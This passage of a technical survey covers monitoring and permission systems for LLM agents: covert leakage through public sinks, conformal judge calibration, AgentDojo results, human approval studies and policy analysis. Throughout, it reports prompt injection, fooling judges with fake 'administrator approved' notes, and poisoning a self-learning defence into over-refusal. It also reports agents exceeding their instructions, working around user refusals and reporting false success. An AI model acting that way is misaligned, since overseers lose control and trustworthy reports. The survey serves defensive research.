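A monitor can verify that the worker received the summary, that it called a scanning tool after the last edit, and that its key signed the report. The signature proves who made the claim, but the monitor cannot verify that the claim is right, because the worker may have misread the text or obeyed an instruction in the contract to report success.

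If conventional software can run the whole check, as with a test suite, the monitor can take the result directly from the tool. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends comparing agents' summaries with the raw action logs, which would expose a worker that reports a scan it never ran. Neither measure helps when the worker read the text but reached the wrong conclusion.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction as its user message, so every task looks authorised within the sub-agent's own conversation. The reviewing model therefore examines each task before the orchestrator delegates it, when the task can still be refused. It also examines the sub-agent's actions at the end, in case something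 the sub-agent read has hijacked it. If it finds a problem at that point, it only adds a warning to the results, so the orchestrator may still act on a false report.

### Why a permitted public sink can carry a secret

DelegateGuard makes no judgements about content, which limits the leaks it can prevent. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if outsiders can read an authorised sink, any monitor that ignores the content and volume of messages permits some run that sends an arbitrary secret there (Proposition 1).

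Let *c* be the capability, and let *h*, *p*, *o*, *L* and *s* be the action's holder, purpose, operation, labels and sink, as before. For any two messages *m* and *m′*, the monitor's decision satisfies:

```
allow(c, h, p, o, L, s, m) = allow(c, h, p, o, L, s, m′)
```

The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose a sink *s* that outsiders can read, and a harmless message *m* that the monitor permits there.
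2. Let *m′* contain the secret, and keep everything else the same.
3. The monitor allowed *m*, so by the equation it also allows *m′*.
4. An outsider reads *s* and learns the secret.

The second step keeps the labels the same, which is realistic if the agent can leave a label out or if the task requires labelled data to influence the public message. Accurate labels do not help in the second case, such as when a code reviewer comments publicly on a secret vulnerability. They do help when the public message needs no confidential data, because the grant can then exclude the label.

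### Limiting what a message can carry

The proposition no longer applies if a company restricts what an agent can write. For example, the code reviewer could choose one of eight fixed comments, such as "approved" or "tests missing", instead of writing freely. The monitor would then examine content only by comparing the comment with a list.

The number of possible messages limits how much an outsider can learn:

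```
one message:    log₂ 8      = 3 bits
ten messages:   log₂ (8¹⁰)  = 30 bits
```

This bound holds however the agent encodes the secret, as long as the number and timing of messages are fixed. If the agent may also stay silent, each turn has nine possibilities and carries up to 3.17 bits. Letting the agent choose when to send messages can add much more.

Thirty bits can represent over a billion values, which is enough to encode any nine-digit identity number, though not a contract. Leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take 43 messages. The company must therefore also limit the total number of messages from all agents that can post to the sink. Even one bit can do harm if it reveals whether the company will accept an offer. Fixed comments also prevent the reviewer from explaining a fault, so they suit status updates better than code review.

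### When a model supplies the judgement

If an agent has to write freely, a company can have a model score each proposed action for risk and have a deterministic gate block any action that scores at or above a threshold. AgentCore policies can do this with prompt-attack scores. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but increases false blocks.

Ray uses a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to find the best possible trade-off. Let *I* be the information available before the action, and let β be the highest acceptable miss rate. The frontier is:

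```
B*(β) = the lowest false-block rate of any rule that
        uses only I and misses at most a share β of violations
```

No threshold, ensemble or software wrapper that uses the same information can do better. More information can lower the frontier, but a given model may perform worse with it. Anthropic found that its reviewing model did worse when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. The reviewing model now receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which also prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action.

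Small error rates add up over a run. If each harmless call has an independent 1% chance of a false block, the share of harmless 50-call runs with at least one is:

```
1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39
```

So the gate interrupts about 39% of these runs. In practice errors tend to cluster in the same runs, which lowers that share, and an interrupted agent can often try something else.

### What a conformal certificate promises

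Conformal calibration chooses the threshold from examples. The company collects *n* known violations and has the model score them. To keep the chance of an unsafe run below δ when a run has *H* steps, it calculates:

```
k = (n + 1) · δ / H, rounded down
threshold = the k-th smallest score among the violations
```

The certificate guarantees that the probability of an unsafe run is at most δ, averaged over future runs and possible sets of calibration examples. It holds for any model and any distribution of scores, provided that future violations are exchangeable with the examples, which roughly means that they come from the same source. It does not limit false blocks.

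If *k* is zero, no example can serve as the threshold, and the gate blocks everything. With 17 violations, one step and a 5% target, *k* is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 rounded down, which is zero. Nineteen violations are enough for a single step, but a 20-step run needs 399. Ray shows that a company can avoid dividing by *H* if it calibrates on complete runs, though those runs must be exchangeable with future ones.

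An attacker can break the exchangeability assumption by rewriting the text that the model judges. If this raises the miss rate by at most η at each step, the bound weakens to δ + *H*η. For a 20-step run, an increase of five percentage points per step is enough to make the bound meaningless. Ray took 35 violations and added a 16-token note to each, claiming that an administrator had approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. The results for the other three, including two Claude models, were inconclusive.

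### Twenty-three judges on AgentDojo

Ray also had 23 models score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 from users and 35 from attackers. Ray measured each model's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen user task. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better. No model was reliably better than Gemma-2-9B, a small open model that scored 0.813.

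Ray then calibrated each judge on half of the examples and tested it on the other half. With a 5% target for misses, all 23 gates blocked everything, because half of 35 violations is too few. The results for Gemma-2-9B show the cost of the looser targets:

| Target miss rate | Measured misses | Upper limit on misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | Not informative | 100% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 78.0% |
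| 20% | 13.8% | 26.4% | Not given |

In the last row, the measured rate meets the target but the upper limit does not, so the data cannot confirm that the gate works as intended. This happened for 42 of the 92 combinations of judge and target.

The experiment probably understates what a good judge can do. The models were given only the instruction, without the conversation or the instruction's source, and an attacker's request for a payment can look just like a user's. Several of the judges are also well behind current models.

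### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Ray describes two hypothetical systems that behave identically without a gate. After being blocked once, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. The same judge has the same error rates in both, but the second system needs more blocking to stay safe. A company cannot determine which of the two it has from runs without a gate, however much data it collects.

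Ray measured the effect by running an agent on AgentDojo 949 times in each of three conditions:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but only by blocking most calls. In a separate set of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without that judge and five succeeded only with it. Those five succeeded because a block had led the agent to take different steps. For the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22, so it may not have reduced successful attacks at all.

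### Whether to let a fallible judge decide

One argument for keeping such judges out of the decision is that an attacker can test wordings until one scores low. Another is that administrators may relax the surrounding rules because they expect the judge to catch what those rules miss. Without a judge, the company has to make the task safer, for instance with fixed messages or private sinks, and can state exactly what the result guarantees. It also has to give up some tasks that need free text in public places.

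The alternative is a judge that can only deny, so an action runs only if the deterministic rules allow it and the judge does not object. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) states that "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse". An attacker who completely fools the judge still cannot take an action that the rules forbid. Proposition 1 shows that the rules cannot catch leaks through a public sink they must permit, so any leak the judge catches there is one the rules would have missed.

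Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether judges catch what rules miss, using 560 actions that a monitor should block. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, about the rate expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, nearly five times the 1.1% expected from independent errors. A judge therefore adds more to a set of rules than to another judge. But the test included no attacker who adapted to the defences, and the rules alone missed 52.9% when tested on unfamiliar cloud-computing actions.

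Yang also found that one judge's miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8% when its requests for human review no longer counted as catches, so escalation protects the system only if a competent person handles it.

On 10,000 real tool calls, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. According to Anthropic, the model usually detected the danger in the actions it missed but wrongly classified them as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

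*Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives its judge, a model, more power. It first checks where a call's arguments came from and whether their values are familiar, and consults the model only if the call is still ambiguous. The model can then allow legitimate payments to new accounts that would otherwise be blocked. But the model is part of the trusted computing base for these ambiguous calls, because an attacker's payment goes through if the model approves it by mistake.

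The deny-only arrangement seems better than having no judge, provided administrators write the rules as if the judge were absent. The judge can still do harm, both by blocking legitimate calls and, as Ray's matched runs show, by issuing a denial that leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, although that attack must also stay within the rules.

### What human approval adds

Users know what they want, which is information that rules and models lack. If an agent proposes to send the contract to a new lawyer, one question to the user may settle whether the lawyer is genuine. Asking for approval also lets a company permit rare exceptions without writing them into the policy.

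People approve too readily when they see many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught only six. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not protecting their own code, but neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions.

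The approval prompt may also omit information the user needs to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for instance, authorises whatever code the script contains.

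Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested better prompts on 80 volunteers. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent builds the file `report.csv` from raw invoices and asks to send it. The tool and recipient are both permitted, so only the file's history reveals the problem. The researchers compared four prompts:

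| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked to the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The facts came from a monitor's record, not the agent's own account, so the agent could not use them to give the reviewer a false report. However, half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than users who rarely see an unsafe request.

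Asking people to set rules in advance did not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Those asked to approve or deny each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. The share was about 20 percentage points lower among those who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the actions beyond the task that these rules sent back to them.

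A reviewer's attention is limited, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out that one reviewer cannot serve many agents. A company can require human approval only for a few consequential actions, such as a first payment to a new account. It can also plant errors to test whether reviewers still notice them.

A refusal may also block less than the user expects. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner describes refusing several requests, only for the agent to continue by another route, and being unable to tell whether it was still within the intended boundary. A monitor can make a refusal last by removing the refused recipient or tool from the task's grant, but it cannot recognise every other action the user would have refused for the same reason.

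## Whether the policy is right

Every guarantee described so far depends on a policy, and a policy can be wrong, as DelegateGuard's unnecessary webhook showed.

Suppose the legal department asks that contract summaries stay inside the company. An administrator writes a rule that agents may email a summary only to a single address ending in `@example.com`. But the company also gives such addresses to outside contractors, one of whom works for the other party to the contract.

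| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the monitor enforce the rule? | Every email passes the monitor, which refuses all other domains | Yes |
| Is the rule consistent? | It allows some emails, refuses others and contradicts no other rule | Yes |
| Does the rule express what its owner meant? | The contractor can receive the summary | No |

Engineers can check whether the policy is enforced by inspecting the monitor and the ways around it, and software can often check whether the policy is consistent. But only the legal department knows what it meant the policy to do, and it may not have thought about contractors.

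A monitor can score well on tests even if its policy is wrong. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) reports a perfect score for a monitor whose policy came from the same labels used to grade the trials, so the score showed only that the monitor enforced its policy. The researchers then wrote a second policy by hand without using the labels, and it did equally well. This is better evidence, but the same group wrote both policies and may have made the same assumptions in each.

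### Whether a right can ever leak

Before deployment, an owner might want proof that no sequence of delegations can give a worker the right to send email. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide this for every system in which subjects can create other subjects and pass on rights.

Their model keeps all rights in a matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Rights change only through commands. A command checks that certain rights are present and then performs a fixed list of operations, each of which can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another subject the right to read it.

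A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that lacks it. A monitor could still refuse a command that would enter the right. The theorem concerns whether we can tell in advance if such a command will ever be issued.

The proof uses Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers. A Turing machine has a finite set of states and an unlimited tape of cells, and it reads and writes one cell at a time. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues show how to turn any such machine into a system of access rights:

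- Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject holds a right named X over itself.
- If the machine is in state q and reading that cell, the subject also holds a right named q over itself.

Each step of the machine becomes a command. For example, suppose that in state q, reading X, the machine writes Y, changes to state p and moves right:

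```
if    s owns s′, and s holds q and X over itself
then  delete q and X from s
      enter Y into s
      enter p into s′
```

If the machine moves past the last cell used so far, another command creates a new subject for the next cell. At most one command can apply at any moment, so the system reproduces the machine's steps exactly. The right named after the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide every leak question could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

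The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe. The question also becomes decidable if nobody can create subjects or objects, though the analysis may still take too long to be practical.

Harrison and colleagues' definition of a leaked right may illustrate the gap between a formal rule and its intended meaning. It counts a right as leaked even if a subject held it at the start, lost it and then got it back. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li think the definition was probably meant to cover only rights that were absent at the start. They show that whether a right can leak is undecidable under that definition too.

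### Why a fixed root makes the question easy

The Turing machine construction needs commands that create rights from nothing, as in the example, where s′ receives p although s never held it. Attenuation forbids such commands, so an administrator can tell whether any descendant of a DelegateGuard grant could ever send data to `external.webhook` just by checking whether the root grant lists that sink.

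Tripunitara and Li give an example in which subjects can create new subjects and files without limit. A subject can get the right to read a file only from another subject that already holds it, and since nobody holds it at the start, nobody can ever get it. Ownership spreads, however, because anyone who creates a file becomes its owner. An agent system has the same weakness if creating a resource gives an agent full rights over it, or if the system issues new root grants while a task is running, and each new root then needs its own check.

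More flexible rules for sharing can make analysis harder. Sandhu's *The Schematic Protection Model* calls general design and tractable analysis "inherently conflicting goals". That model can be analysed when creation follows certain restrictions. However, Sandhu's *Undecidability of Safety for the Schematic Protection Model with Cyclic Creates* (1992) shows that the safety question becomes undecidable again when types of subject can create one another in a cycle. Useful systems often avoid this problem. For an established scheme in which owners share their own resources, Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* gives an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input size.

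### What software can prove about Cedar policies

Cedar's lack of loops and stored state also makes its policies easier to analyse than ordinary programs. Cedar Analysis, an open-source tool from AWS, translates policies into logical formulas and reasons about all possible requests instead of a sample of test cases. It can determine:

- whether a policy can never allow anything, for example because it requires a customer to be in both the gold and platinum tiers
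- whether a policy allows every request for an action
- whether one policy cancels another, as when a forbid policy covers everything that a permit policy would allow
- whether a change makes the policies more permissive, less permissive or neither.

In AWS's example of a change, a shop gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An administrator narrows this exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the policy look stricter. Let *q* be the quantity and let L mean that the order includes a limited-edition product:

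```
old policy:  q ≥ 50  and  not L
new policy:  q ≥ 50  and  not (L and q > 200)

allowed only by the new policy:
    q ≥ 50  and  L  and  q ≤ 200

allowed only by the old policy:
    q ≥ 50  and  not L  and  L  and  q > 200
```

An order of 73 limited-edition items satisfies the first of the two comparisons. Nothing satisfies the second, because it requires L to be both true and false, so the tool reports the new policy as more permissive. It cannot determine whether the shop wanted to discount those 73 items.

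AWS runs the analysis when an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, and the operation fails if the analysis finds a logical error. Cedar's developers also maintain a formal model of the language in the proof assistant Lean. They have used the model to prove properties of the evaluation rules, such as that a matching forbid policy always overrides a permit, and they test the production engine against it. The proofs and tests are good evidence that Cedar applies policies correctly, but they don't show whether a company wrote the policies it wanted.

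The rule about contract summaries would pass all the checks for logical errors. The tool would report it as more permissive than a policy listing each employee's address, but an administrator who thought of writing that list would probably have made that list the rule.

FORGE's Datalog policies also allow some checks before deployment. Palumbo and colleagues mention searching for contradictions, redundant rules and the conditions under which a sensitive action would be blocked. But these checks are not always complete for fully recursive policies. A Cedar policy applies to one request, whereas a recursive rule must work for event graphs of any size, and no algorithm can decide whether two recursive Datalog programs always give the same answers. As with Ray's counter policies, a monitor can easily evaluate a rule during a run even when nobody can fully analyse it beforehand.

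### Translating written rules into formal ones

Most companies write their rules in ordinary language. A language model can translate them into a formal policy, but the result may be valid code with the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues found that on one benchmark, 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the correct meaning. Access rules could be mistranslated too, but they may be easier or harder to translate, so the rate could differ.

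*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) notes that missing constraints and wrongly expressed denials can give people too much access. It concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting the original text, not writing the code. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) has the model only fill in a fixed template, which a conventional compiler turns into a policy. The compiler cannot introduce random errors, but the model still has to interpret each sentence.

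AWS has a model translate an administrator's description into Cedar policies, and software checks that the tools and parameters in them exist. Cedar Analysis then looks for impossible conditions and for policies that allow or deny everything, and the model uses the findings to revise the policies. AWS reports that this significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures. The process can catch a rule that permits every email, but not one that permits emails to the wrong group of people.

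Palumbo and colleagues recommend two further checks. The first is for coverage, which means that each relevant requirement in the text has at least one formal rule representing it. This check can reveal a requirement that the translator left out. The second is for faithfulness, which means that the text justifies each formal rule, and it can reveal a rule that the translator invented.

The legal department's request could pass both checks. The rule about `@example.com` represents its only requirement, that summaries stay inside the company, and a reviewer could reasonably accept that the request justifies the rule. Neither check reveals that "inside the company" and "has a company address" describe different groups. Both checks also rely on someone's judgement about meaning, and a language model making that judgement may repeat the translator's mistake.

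The paper on Next Generation Access Control uses back-translation, which turns the formal policy back into ordinary language for comparison with the original. This could help here if the result read "anyone with a company address", but not if it read "company recipients".

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets a stricter standard, under which the text and the formal policy must lead to the same decision in every state the system can reach. The paper acknowledges that nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. It asks whether restricting how people write the rules could make such checks reliable enough to be useful.

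### Permissions generated for each task

A model can also generate a new policy for each request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, in which a model writes rules from the user's request and other trusted information, such as the names of the user's folders. Conventional software then enforces the rules. Each rule comes with a written reason so that people can review it.

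One of the paper's examples shows why reviewers need to compare each rule with its stated reason. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the stated reason is that the recipient must be on the list of work users, but the rule accepts any address at the company's domain.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how often such permissions are wrong. The study used 600 invented office tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of 15. These are the results on 100 tasks kept for testing:

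| Model | Tasks with an unnecessary permission | Tasks missing a necessary permission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on 500 tasks | 23% | 21% |

RoBERTa-large is far smaller than Claude Haiku and can run on a company's own computers. It granted fewer permissions, which was safer but would have interrupted more work. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a model would be fit for real use only if fewer than 10% of tasks were missing a permission and average precision was at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings tested.

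A list of permitted tools is a crude policy. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates policies that specify sequences of calls and refer to the results of earlier calls. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice from Acme, the policy can require the agent to read the invoice list first, pay only Acme and pay the amount on the invoice.

To measure how broad these policies were, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. They then asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The test assumes that the attacker cannot influence the initial policy. They compared Sapien with generated lists of permitted tools on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks:

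| Test | Attacks ruled out by tool lists | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon was harder because its attacks used the same tools and data as the user's task. Most of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, such as writing false content to a file that the agent was supposed to write. But 16% of the remaining attacks on Toolathlon succeeded because the model wrote a looser policy than it could have, for example by naming a folder instead of a file. In one AgentDojo case, the model got a parameter's name wrong, which left the real parameter unrestricted.

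Other policies were too narrow. One required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Overall, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than without a policy. Generating the policy also took an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task, about a fifth of the total time.

Even an accurate generator cannot produce a precise policy from a vague request. If a user writes "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either, even if one is an attacker.

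### When untrusted text changes the policy

Conseca and Sapien both keep untrusted text away from the model that writes the initial policy. This becomes impossible when the user delegates the choice of task, for instance by asking the agent to do whatever is on a web page's to-do list. Sapien then first allows the agent only to read that page, and generates the rest of the policy from its contents. This is narrower than allowing every tool from the start, but anyone who can edit the page can add permissions.

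Boundary laundering between agents can have the same effect, because a policy generated from the orchestrator's instructions to the worker may allow what the injected sentence asked for. Noyan acknowledges that a classifier will grant too much if an attacker has altered the task description. Requiring the worker's permissions to stay within the orchestrator's grant limits the damage.

Progent can have a model update the policy in response to tool results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in those results may lead the model to relax the rules. *Progent* (2025) tested this risk with three attacks aimed at the update process, including text that told the model to allow all tools. The tests simulated a careless user by automatically approving every update, and the paper reports that the defence held against all three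 attacks.

Untrusted text can also make a policy too strict. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) attacked SED, a defence that learns rules from past attacks. They planted an instruction to add an outsider to a private Slack channel, and the agent obeyed. SED correctly classed the episode as harmful, but it learned a rule so broad that the agent began to refuse legitimate requests to add people. Agents completed all 50 such requests before the attack and 18 of 50 afterwards. Unrelated tasks were unaffected and the defence still blocked the original injection, so a security test alone would not have revealed the problem.

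The attack works only if the agent obeys the planted instruction, and three of the five models tested as agents resisted it. But SED sometimes learned overly strict rules without any attacker, because its judge mistook legitimate actions for harmful ones. Noor and Jiang then added a check that tests each new rule on legitimate requests and has the model narrow any rule that would block them. The model successfully narrowed nine of ten rules that were too broad. The check reduced the refusals but did not eliminate them.

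### Fixed rules or task-specific permissions

People can review and analyse a fixed rule before any agent runs, but the rule cannot take into account why an agent is acting. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a payment tool, which an agent needs to refund a customer but not to summarise an inbox. A fixed rule that allows the tool for refunds also leaves it available to an attacker while the agent summarises the inbox.

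Tsai and Bagdasarian compared generated policies with fixed ones on 20 computer tasks. Agents completed an average of 12.0 tasks with generated policies, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Only the generated policies let agents finish tasks while also stopping them from obeying a planted email when the task did not call for doing so. However, the fixed policies were deliberately simple, and a company would probably write better ones.

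Task-specific permissions make the model that interprets the request part of the trusted computing base. Palumbo and colleagues avoid this in FORGE by requiring a fixed policy, and accept that the policy will not adapt to new kinds of task.

A company can combine fixed rules with model-generated permissions by letting the generated permissions narrow the rules but never extend them. The model's mistakes can then block legitimate work, but they cannot let an agent do anything the fixed rules forbid. In Noyan's tests, fixed limits for each department removed 27.9% of the available permissions, weighted by risk. Adding the trained classifier raised this to 84.4%, though that figure includes permissions the classifier removed by mistake. If the classifier fails completely, only the much weaker fixed limits remain.

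Extra fixed prohibitions did little to fill that gap. Noyan tested rules prohibiting risky combinations of permissions and found no measurable benefit while the classifier was working. Without the classifier, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions in three departments, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

The combination would help with the contract summary if the user asked to receive it personally, because the generated policy could permit only the user's address. But if the user asked the agent to send it to "everyone working on the deal", the model would have to decide whether that included the contractor, and the fixed rule would allow either answer.
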